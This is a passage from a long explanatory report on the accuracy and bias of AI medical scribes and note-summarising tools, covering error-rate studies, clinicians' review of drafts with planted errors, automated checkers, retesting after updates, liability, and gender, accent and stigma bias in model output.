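None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which might have prevented the invented identities and calendar dates. Excluding those errors lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. The rate for a scribe with access to a record could be higher or lower than this, because the record could prevent other errors too, or introduce new ones if it contained mistakes.

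Fox and his co-authors work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluating. They chose a strict standard, which is somewhat reassuring, because a company that wanted to alarm people could have led with 96.5%. They also published their instructions to the models and all 618 findings, with the evidence from the transcripts. But they withheld the notes because of the vendors' terms, so outsiders can't recheck the results for a particular product.

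The census also didn't look for biased or stigmatising language, so it provides no evidence either way about bias.

The searching and reviewing cost about $530 in model fees for all 565 notes, so Supply Ontario could afford to test its approved scribes this way after every major update, though playing the audio to the scribes takes as long as the consultations themselves.

### What doctors found in their own notes

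At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors volunteered to try a scribe with real patients in July and August 2024. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports that the doctors rated 356 of the 7,545 notes the scribe drafted. They found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5% and "accidental inclusions", which are things someone said but the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person, in 9.3%.

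The doctors also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, on a scale from 0 to 5. In 19 notes (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5. These errors included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan.

In all, 32% of the notes had some problem, almost exactly the census figure. The match is probably a coincidence. The Davis doctors counted whatever they noticed, including small mistakes, but they relied on their memory of a visit that had typically ended about four hours earlier, so they probably missed more errors. The models in the census had the full transcript but rejected anything debatable, so they probably discarded more errors.

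The Davis figures may be too low. The volunteers were early adopters, and they spent a median of 38 seconds filling in each form. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The automated reviewer may have raised some false alarms, but the clinicians probably missed some errors too.

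The Davis doctors reported bias in only four notes. Neither that count nor the low count of stigmatising language in the Wisconsin trial shows whether similar patients got similar notes.

Complaints from users provide further evidence from real clinics. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied the comments that doctors in a large American hospital system typed into a scribe's app. Medication errors were the largest group, at 18.5% of the safety-related comments, and they also fell within the largest group in the census. Doctors commented on only 467 of 50,123 visits, but the other notes weren't necessarily correct, because a busy doctor may fix an error without reporting it. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, and one left 151 comments. Reports like these can alert a hospital to a problem, but they don't show how often it happens.

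### Rates per sentence, per note and per error

Some published error rates are far lower than one in three. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report a hallucination rate of 1.47%. The team, from the scribe company Tortus, had GPT-4 write notes on 25 of the PriMock57 consultations, using 18 set-ups. Fifty doctors checked the notes sentence by sentence.

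The figure of 1.47% is a share of sentences. The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences among the 12,999 in 450 notes, or 0.42 per note. An average note had about 29 sentences. If the hallucinations fell at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. It would be lower if they clustered in a few bad notes, as they probably did, because some of the set-ups were much worse than others. Still, a vendor advertising 1.5% and a critic warning of one note in three could both be describing the same notes.

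Asgari and colleagues' omission rate has a different denominator. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the doctors marked 1,712 (3.45%) as clinically relevant but missing from the notes. There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate. Small talk also lowers the omission rate, because it adds sentences to the transcript even when the scribe leaves out the same facts.

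Other researchers report each kind of error as a share of all errors. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, describes a test of two commercial scribes on 11 scripted visits. The 44 resulting notes contained 127 errors, and omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. These shares don't show how good a scribe is. Suppose a scribe makes eight omissions and two hallucinations in ten notes, and an update then removes only the hallucinations. The omission share rises from 80% to 100%, even though the scribe has improved.

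The 191 hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' study were 10% of all errors. The same sentences can be reported as 1.5%, 10% or roughly 35%, depending on what the researcher divides by.

Comparing the figures fairly requires the same definition of an error as well as the same unit. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% of notes at Davis, but the two groups defined an omission differently. At Davis it was anything the doctor would have included when writing the note without AI, so what counted depended on the doctor.

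### How good are human notes?

An AI scribe that makes an error in a third of its notes could still be an improvement if doctors make errors in more of theirs. Neither the census nor the Davis pilot had human-written notes for comparison.

The most direct comparison of hallucinations comes from a vendor, Suki. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) took recordings of 97 real visits and had both Suki's scribe and a physician write a note from each. Two clinicians then rated both notes without knowing which was which. They saw hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'.

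On this measure the scribe was 11 percentage points worse than a human, though readers who saw only the 31% would probably blame AI for all of it. The human figure has problems too. The physicians who wrote the notes hadn't attended the visits, and each specialty had only one, so one careless writer could have shifted the result. A doctor who was in the room might make fewer mistakes, or might make more when writing from memory at the end of the day.

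Overall, the raters preferred the scribe's notes by 47% to 39%. They found these notes more thorough and better organised, but less accurate and less concise. A hospital that chooses a scribe by asking its doctors which notes they like could therefore end up with more invented content.

The Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the US military, got a much worse result for AI. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five acted primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities, such as accuracy and usefulness, without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI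 notes 20.3, according to HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026).

The researchers made some of the recordings difficult on purpose. Two featured non-English accents, one had background noise and one had a speaker wearing a mask, according to the trade outlet Federal Practitioner. The gaps were wider with the noise and the mask. These conditions are common in clinics, so including them was reasonable. But the human writers had the advantage of not having other patients waiting, as they would in a clinic. The researchers' contracts kept them from interpreting the results for individual vendors, so a buyer can't tell whether all 11 products did badly or a few lowered the average.

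A smaller trial in an outpatient clinic had the opposite result. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment, using a similar questionnaire. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, and the clinicians' own notes averaged 34.6. The AI notes scored especially well on thoroughness and organisation, which were two of the three weakest areas for AI notes in the veterans' study.

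The products and working conditions may explain part of this contradiction, and the questionnaire may explain some of the rest. All three comparisons used versions of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which asks raters for their impressions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07, which is close to no agreement. Averaging over 30 raters helps, but small differences in these scores don't mean much. Human notes did score higher on accuracy in all three comparisons, although in the outpatient trial the difference was only 4.83 against 4.67 out of 5.

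Counting errors in human notes instead of scoring them doesn't remove the disagreement. For *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), five clinicians corrected notes on all 57 PriMock57 consultations, including notes written by the consulting doctors. Asgari and colleagues cite this work for an average of one error and four omissions per human note. In one of their best set-ups, GPT-4 made three hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note. They conclude that a language model can make fewer errors than a human. Their comparison is weak evidence for this, though it may be true, because different people counted the errors under different rules and the team had adjusted its instructions to GPT-4 using the same 25 consultations.

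Even doctors following the same rules can disagree widely about how many errors a note contains. In *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021), three doctors marked the errors in the same set of notes. They counted three, five and zero incorrect statements in one machine-written note, and zero, two and three in one human-written note.

All these comparisons also leave out the usual practice, in which a doctor corrects the scribe's draft. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow in Oregon who has tested five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that she knew of no research on the edited note, the version that goes into the patient's chart. How much better the edited note is than the draft depends on how many errors doctors catch.

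## Planted errors and the case for training

Vendors, hospitals and ministries often answer worries about faulty drafts by pointing out that a clinician reviews and signs each one. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, note that this assurance holds only if clinicians can find the errors and actually review the drafts. Researchers can test both conditions by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the clinicians correct.

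### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment with planted errors in draft replies to patients' messages. Language models now help draft such replies in more than 100 health systems, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts, edited them as they saw fit and sent them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One got a drug's name wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

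In epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 doctors each handled four drafts containing an error. For each error, 13 to 15 doctors failed to make an adequate correction, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. Of the 80 drafts, between 54 and 58 went out with the error uncorrected. One doctor corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

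Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word, so for every error, at least four doctors edited the draft and still left the error in. Hospitals should therefore be careful about treating edits as proof of checking. Taylor (2026) reports that doctors in the Davis pilot left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. The doctors found no problem in most of the notes they rated, and a careful reviewer would leave a correct note alone. Some of the unedited notes may therefore have been checked, although a commentary in Medical Economics (2026) takes them as a sign of how tempting it is to stop checking.

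The experiment has important limits. Every message came with a draft, so the experiment did not measure how many doctors would have missed the blood clot when writing their own reply. No real patient was at risk, which may have made the doctors less careful. The results come from only four errors, and other errors might be easier or harder to spot. Clinical notes are longer than messages, which makes them harder to check, but the doctor was at the visit and can remember some of it.

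### Reviews of notes and summaries

As of October 2026, Raka and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether trainees catch errors in the AI notes they sign. The closest recent evidence concerns summaries. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to review AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays and highlight important facts in the source that the summary lacked. The clinicians completed 75 reviews. The omissions arose when a language model wrote the summaries, and the researchers didn't plant them. A second model, GPT-5, identified the omissions for scoring.

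Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. Their conditions were favourable, because they could see the source, knew to look for missing facts and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review. A doctor who spent that long on each of 20 patients would need almost four hours a day, while a scribe saves about a quarter of an hour. Some of the sources were long hospital records, so a note on a short visit should take less time to check, but comparing it thoroughly with the transcript would probably still use up all the time the scribe saves.

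In *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025), William Small and colleagues at NYU Langone in New York compared how time-pressed residents (doctors in specialist training) edited summaries drafted by a language model and by physicians. The residents edited a smaller share of the AI summaries, but senior doctors who reviewed the summaries flagged more inaccuracies in the AI ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

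### Automation bias and missing facts

Small's explanation was automation bias, in which polished text convinces readers that it is correct. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, adds that time pressure and heavy workloads make this bias worse. It also notes the irony that hospitals buy these tools to save effort, but clinicians may save effort only by checking less carefully.

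*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. A scribe's note becomes much harder to verify once the recording is gone. The review also describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made their decisions far more accurate, but wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than they were with no advice.

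Reliable software can also make people less attentive. Fourteen of Biro's 18 drafts had no planted errors, and the researchers suggest that this may have made the doctors less attentive. Suppose a scribe makes an error in 30 of 100 notes and doctors correct 15 of them, leaving 15 faulty notes in the record. An update cuts the faulty drafts to 20, but the doctors relax and correct only four, leaving 16 faulty notes, one more than before the update. If the update had cut the faulty drafts to 10, the records would have improved even if doctors had stopped checking. A large improvement in the drafts can therefore outweigh any loss of attention, but a small one may not.

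Omissions are probably harder for doctors to notice than false statements, because nothing on the screen points to the missing fact. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher, told Federal Practitioner that scribes tend to fill gaps with plausible language, which can hide the omission.

The evidence from human reviewers doesn't clearly support this reasoning. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, point out that the doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as false statements, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is weak because it rests on four drafts. The omissions were also unusual, because in each one the draft failed to draw a conclusion, such as a possible blood clot, from symptoms the patient had described in the message. When a scribe leaves out an allergy, by contrast, the doctor may see nothing on the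 screen that points to it. An experiment that planted both kinds of error in clinical notes could settle the question.

### Software that checks the draft

A second language model can check the draft against the transcript and flag problems before the doctor signs. This works fairly well for statements the draft contains. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite in their census, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays.

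Checkers do much worse on omissions. In the companion paper to the census, Fox and colleagues took complete notes and deleted one fact from each, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. They then tested eight simple checker designs. None was usable on single notes. The most sensitive design flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32% of the complete ones.

The team also tested the checker that their company, Composo, uses in its products. Its instructions stated that omissions are not errors, and deleting that line didn't help. Telling the checker to report significant omissions raised the share it caught from 13% to 26%, with false alarms unchanged at 12%. Most other changes, such as asking eight times and combining the answers, made the checkers flag more or fewer notes both with and without errors, but didn't make them much better at telling the two apart.

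The two methods that list the transcript's facts first did better, probably because a question like "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine. The more cautious method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, raised false alarms on 2.7% of the complete notes and named the missing fact. The more sensitive one caught just over a third. If omissions were as common as in the census, 154 of 1,000 notes would have one, and the more sensitive method would catch 57 of these and miss 97. It would also flag 52 complete notes, so about half of its flags would be right.

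Those rates changed when the team tested notes written by the three commercial scribes instead of constructed notes. With the same setting, the more sensitive checker flagged 85% of the notes with a verified omission and 44% of the notes with no error recorded in the census. Some apparent false alarms were probably right, because the census excluded many debatable omissions. With a stricter setting, the checker caught 32% of the notes with omissions and had 5% false alarms. One of the simple designs was useless with a model from OpenAI's GPT family, but with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro it caught about 20% of the notes with omissions and had 2% false alarms. Newer models may well do better, although both families were much weaker on omissions than on false statements.

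Flags improve a note only if somebody acts on them. In about half of their 75 reviews, Bedi and colleagues gave the clinicians a checker that marked facts in the source that the summary had probably left out. In those reviews, either the clinician or the checker pointed out 79.0% of omissions, compared with 50.4% in the reviews without a checker, and the reviews took no longer. But the clinicians themselves highlighted only 60.3%, and the increase from 50.4% could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In an automated check of the edited summaries, editing had reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the flags. The checker brought more missing facts to the clinicians' attention, but there is no good evidence that it made the final summaries more complete.

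Software can also repair the draft. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, extracted the medical concepts from each transcript, checked the draft for them and had a language model add any that were missing. This increased the share of the clinician's own content in the note by up to 7 percentage points. After its study, NYU Langone took a simpler approach and linked every fact in an AI summary to its source. These links should make false statements quicker to check, but they can't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link.

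### Teaching clinicians to check

"Continuing training" can mean teaching clinicians to use and check these tools, or updating the models as medicine changes. The American Medical Association's survey found that most doctors would welcome the teaching.

Medical schools have been slow to provide this training. In May 2026, Raka and colleagues reviewed public material from the 25 US medical schools with the most federal research funding. Two had formally added AI to their core curriculum and two were running pilots, but none of the curricula the researchers found covered AI scribes. A hospital residency programme that tried scribes with 48 residents proposed seven safeguards, matched to the skills that the US accreditation body expects of residents, but other programmes don't have to adopt them. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warned clinicians about automation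 bias in its 2025 guidance on scribes, and OntarioMD tells doctors to review every note. Doctors who know about the bias and review every note can still be poor at finding errors.

Raka and colleagues propose teaching the review of AI notes as a practical skill. Trainees would take part in a simulated visit, then correct an AI note containing planted errors. The errors would become subtler as the trainees improved. Trainees would also estimate how many errors they had caught and compare their estimate with the actual number. They would still write some notes without AI, because writing a note teaches a doctor to decide what matters. Residents have the strongest incentive to rely on AI scribes. In the study of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, residents who adopted a scribe spent 94 fewer minutes in the record system per eight scheduled hours, compared with 13 fewer for adopters as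 a whole.

It is not yet known whether such teaching helps clinicians catch more errors in notes. The nearest trial, preregistered as *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), concerned diagnosis. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They then worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. According to NEJM Clinician, doctors whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those with error-free suggestions.

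This result shows that 20 hours of teaching didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice, but the teaching may still have helped. The trial had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats trials without the necessary comparison group only as a source of hypotheses. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to the course or to no course, then give both groups the same notes. Some of the notes should be free of errors, to test whether the course makes doctors so suspicious that they change correct statements.

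### Updating the models and testing them again

A language model learns from text written before a certain date, so its medical knowledge becomes outdated. Old vaccination advice like that in Biro's experiment is a typical result. The models in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* drew on past replies at one medical centre, and their answers could not reflect guideline changes after March 2023.

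Scribes are less exposed to this problem than tools that give advice, because they should record what the doctor said, whatever the current guideline is. But if a drug is newer than the training data, a scribe may replace its name with that of an older drug that sounds similar. A vendor can retrain the model, but it is usually faster to supply current guidelines and drug lists for the model to consult as it writes.

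Any such change can introduce new errors, and hospitals may not be told about it, as the Wisconsin researchers warned. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three scribes in their census, so they could only record the dates when they collected the notes.

The remedy is to keep a fixed set of recordings and run them through the scribe after each update. A hospital would need about 350 notes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of notes with an error, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Serious errors are rarer, so detecting a rise in them takes more notes. At Davis, 5.3% of notes had one, and detecting a rise to 8% would take about 1,300 notes from each version. At the census's prices, checking both batches would cost roughly $2,500 in model fees. A vendor or a province could afford this, but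 it would be a nuisance for a small practice, so it makes sense to test centrally and publish the results.

The test also has to cover the checker. When Fox and colleagues applied one checker at the same setting to all three scribes, its false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71%. An update that changed only a scribe's style might therefore change the number of flags without making the notes better or worse. Doctors' reviews also need retesting, because doctors may check less carefully once the drafts improve.

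### Responsibility for the signed note

Relying on trained reviewers can shift work, and perhaps blame, from the company that built the software to doctors who cannot inspect or change it. Preum, one of the researchers interviewed in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), warns that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". Her team found that adapting a message-drafting model to each doctor's way of communicating improved accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%, which suggests that better products can reduce the need for checking. Some faults are clearly the vendor's responsibility. If a scribe often leaves out diagnoses, as one in the census did, fixing the scribe makes more sense than teaching thousands of doctors to look for the omissions.

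Some checking will always fall to the clinician. As Topaz points out, an audio-based scribe can document only what people say aloud. If a doctor notices a swollen ankle and doesn't mention it, the scribe can't put it in the note, however much the software improves. Doctors who know what to look for can also report faults that the vendor hasn't noticed. These are good reasons to train clinicians, but vendors are still responsible for finding and fixing their own errors. A vendor that relies on doctors' review to make its product safe should also measure how many errors doctors catch when they use it, as Biro and colleagues did for messages.

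Doctors themselves hold that whoever signs a note is responsible for it. The president of the Canadian Medical Association took this position in the dispute over Ontario's scribes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, written by cardiologists, also holds the clinician fully responsible for a signed note, even though their scribe once turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care. After a patient described a history of cancer, the scribe also added advice to continue chemotherapy to the cardiology note.

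Legal liability is less clear and depends on the country. In common-law systems, a patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. Signing a note makes it hard for the doctor to disclaim it, but doesn't prove negligence. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, a doctor who missed it could argue that a reasonably careful colleague would have done the same, although a court may decide that the usual practice isn't careful enough. The hospital may be liable as the doctor's employer, and the vendor may be liable under its contract or product liability law. Sánchez describes accountability for such software as spread across its developers, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it. An injured patient may therefore have to pursue several parties, each of which can blame the others.

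Evidence about who made the error may also be missing. Requiring doctors to sign off on notes, which Ontario did not do, would record their approval but not what the scribe originally wrote. If the hospital keeps only the final version, nobody can tell whether a false allergy came from the scribe or the doctor. Keeping the unedited draft with the signed note would show which it was, without the hospital having to keep the recording.

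## The same care records summarised for men and women

A doctor who checks a draft against the visit may catch a wrong dose but will rarely catch bias, because bias shows only when somebody compares what the software writes about different patients. Suppose a summary says that an elderly woman went into hospital after a fall and had "health complications". This is true, so a reviewer has no reason to change it. But it looks vague beside a summary of the same record with a man's name, which lists delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19.

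Google's Gemma model wrote both summaries in an experiment at the London School of Economics (LSE). In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had four language models summarise the care records of 617 older people, with each person described once as a woman and once as a man. Social workers write these records when they assess what help someone needs. Councils allocate care according to need, so a person whose summary understates their needs could receive less help. Over half of England's councils use language models to support social workers, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), but it is unclear which models they use.

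### How the test worked

Rickman started with records written between 2010 and 2020 on 3,046 older adults from one London council. He kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words, then removed those that mentioned domestic violence and those that would make no sense with the sex changed, such as any mentioning a mastectomy. Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling and punctuation, then wrote a second version of each text in which "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "lady" became "gentleman". Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences didn't match in number and length, which left 617 pairs.

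In this counterfactual test, any prejudice in the social worker's wording appears in both versions, so it can't explain a difference between the summaries. The test therefore measures bias the model adds, but not bias it copies from the record.

Rickman took his standard of fairness from earlier work by Kusner and colleagues. Applied to summaries, it requires that

P(summary | record, woman) = P(summary | record, man)

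for every possible summary. The formula compares probabilities because a model's wording varies from run to run, so a single unequal pair proves little. Rickman had each model summarise every version six times, with a different length limit each time. Four models, two versions and six limits gave 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (LSE's announcement mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.)

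Two of the models, Llama 3 and Gemma, came out in 2024. The other two, Meta's BART and Google's T5, dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks.

### Sentiment, themes and single words

The first measure was sentiment, or how positive or negative a text sounds. Rickman tried three scoring programs on the original pairs and dropped one because it scored identical texts differently for men and women. The other two both rated Gemma's summaries as more positive for women. The gap was 0.042, or about four sentences in a hundred, on SiEBERT, which labels each sentence positive or negative. It was 0.007 on Regard, which uses a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3, neither gap was statistically distinguishable from zero.

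These scores are weak evidence by themselves. The two programs' scores were barely correlated (0.09), and neither program had been trained on care records. A more positive summary also isn't necessarily a better one, since leaving out a person's dementia makes a summary more positive.

For the second measure, Rickman counted words from four lists, each covering one theme. These words appeared equally often in the original texts for both sexes.

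| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language, such as "rude" | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. None of Llama 3's differences was statistically significant. The significance tests treat every word as independent, but six summaries came from each version of a record, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of the Gemma result.

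The third measure, which compared individual words, showed larger gaps. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It used "despite" more for women (753 times, against 478 for men), often in sentences about a woman coping despite her impairments. No word differed significantly in Llama 3's summaries.

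One pair of summaries describes the same 84-year-old, who lives alone, once as a man and once as a woman. The man is said to have a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, while the woman is described as independent and managing her own personal care despite her limitations. A social worker using these summaries to decide whom to visit first would probably choose the man.

Most pairs differed less than this one. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex, so "complex" appeared in at most 4.5% of the men's and 2.8% of the women's. The most common difference was that Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing him. It used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Describing the document takes up room in a short summary, which may be one reason Gemma left out facts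 about women, although the gap in sentiment did not clearly depend on the length limit.

The summaries could have differed because Gemma added illnesses for men or because it left them out for women. To find out which, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and compared them with the original records. Across all four models, he found only 18 cases of a term that wasn't in the record. Gemma was therefore mostly omitting women's problems, and a check for hallucinations alone would have missed the bias.

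### Why the contrast with Llama 3 matters

Gemma and Llama 3 were of similar size, came out in the same year and summarised the same records. Only Gemma's summaries treated men and women differently on these measures, so this kind of bias is avoidable. Newer models aren't automatically fairer, because Gemma showed more differences than the two models from 2019. A council therefore needs to see results for the model it is buying.

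Llama 3 prepared the texts it was later tested on, which is a weakness because text in its own style may have been easier for it to summarise. But Llama 3 had processed both versions of each record, and all four models received the same pairs, so this doesn't readily explain why Gemma's summaries differed between men and women. Rickman also repeated the test on about 400 synthetic case notes and got a similar pattern for both models.

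Llama 3's good result may not hold for other kinds of text. Rickman cites another team that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia. His measures could also miss subtle differences in tone or the order of facts.

Google said its teams would examine the findings, according to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025).

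### Bias from training text and old records

Some of the bias comes from the models' training text. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review from 2025, covers 16 studies of gender bias, mostly in older models, and 15 of those studies found it. In one, GPT-3.5 used more words for assertiveness and independence in recommendation letters for men. Journals may be more likely to publish studies that find bias, so this proportion could exaggerate how common it is.

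Medical records are part of the problem because clinicians' own notes differ between groups. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* reports higher odds of stigmatising language in Black patients' notes than in white patients'. But in the fully adjusted analysis, Black patients also had 19% higher odds of a note containing language that respected their preferences or autonomy. A scribe could reduce bias by replacing a clinician's loaded phrases with neutral ones, so the evaluation framework proposed in *Beyond Time Saved* includes whether scribes amplify, weaken or shift the patterns already in the record.

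The wording of old records can also affect a model's output. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They wrote a neutral version of each case, then replaced between one and 21 phrases with wording that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it. They kept the vital signs and laboratory results the same.

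For each case, the models chose one of four treatment plans, which the researchers scored from 0 for the most dismissive to 100 for the most comprehensive. All nine models chose less care on average when the record contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence shifted the decisions, and more sentences shifted them further. Language expressing doubt reduced treatment more than language expressing blame or contempt. Changing the patient's name, age, sex or race had far less effect.

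The result is harder to interpret because more treatment isn't always better, particularly when the top option is a large dose of a strong opioid. Some replacements also changed the information, not just the tone. One replaced a statement that the patient had eight to ten pain crises a year and typically needed opioids with "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently". But "insists" and "reports" convey the same facts, and a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which word an earlier doctor chose.

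Having a model rewrite the record neutrally before it makes a decision does not reliably remove the bias. Huang and colleagues tested this with the most affected model for each disease. It worked less well than letting the model reason for longer, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. Tools that summarise a patient's history are more exposed to this problem than a scribe that hears only today's conversation.

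### Bias from speech recognition

A scribe's transcript can add bias of its own. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that accented, fast or unclear speech can fit several transcripts. The software picks one using patterns from its training data, and the note is then based on that transcript.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which counts the words a program substitutes (S), deletes (D) or inserts (I) and divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

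word error rate = 100 × (S + D + I) / N.

If a patient says "I did not take it" and the software drops "not", the error rate is one word in five, or 20%. Dropping "um" from a five-word sentence gives the same error rate but does no harm.

Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, measured this rate in recordings of nurses visiting patients at home in New York. Amazon's general speech recognition had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. For Amazon's medical version, the rates were 54% and 37%. OpenAI's Whisper had higher rates for both groups, at 75% and 72%, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

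The transcripts came from only five Black and five white patients, so one person who spoke unclearly could have moved the averages. The error rates are high partly because the researchers counted every missing "um" and repetition. Errors on medical terms such as drug names were more frequent for white patients, although there were only 21 such terms. The direction of the overall gap is still credible, because earlier research on commercial speech recognition found nearly twice as many errors for African American speakers.

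*AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* (Draper, Leake and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete scribe by running the same consultations through it with different accents for the doctor or the patient. The results were more reassuring, as neither the patient's accent (p = 0.85) nor the doctor's (p = 0.98) significantly changed the number of errors in the summary. The scribe's language model may have corrected some transcription mistakes from context or left out the affected words.

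But the accent test reported in *Clinical AI scribes face speech variability test* covered only 70 consultations, and most of the voices were synthetic and easy to understand, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The transcripts of accented speech did contain mistakes in the final sounds of words, some of which affected negation, as in "did" and "didn't". In separate recordings of people with speech impairments, the scribe recognised the speech of people with a cleft palate almost perfectly, but did much worse with phonological impairment, in which a speaker leaves out or swaps sounds.

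*Accents Still Confuse AI*, by Fatapour and colleagues, tested Whisper on clinical English. According to a summary on Synapse Social, error rates were significantly higher for non-native speakers, and correcting the transcripts with GPT-4o restored the lost accuracy. However, a model that chooses the most plausible word may replace an unusual but accurate word with a common one.

Evidence from AI scribes already in use is mostly anecdotal. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), eight of the clinicians interviewed blamed accents or unclear audio for wrong terms in their drafts, and some also had to correct patients' pronouns. The Veterans Health Administration's test of 11 scribes included non-native speakers, but its five recordings concerned different medical problems, so it can't isolate the effect of an accent.

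Patients who need an interpreter face another risk. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) describes simulated visits in which interpreters made scripted mistakes while two commercial scribes took notes. Over half of the mistakes ended up in the notes, more often when the interpreter had mistranslated the patient than the clinician. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would probably have written down many of the same mistakes, and the study didn't include human notes for comparison. But later readers can't tell from a signed note that the words were the interpreter's.

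### Race, income and other labels

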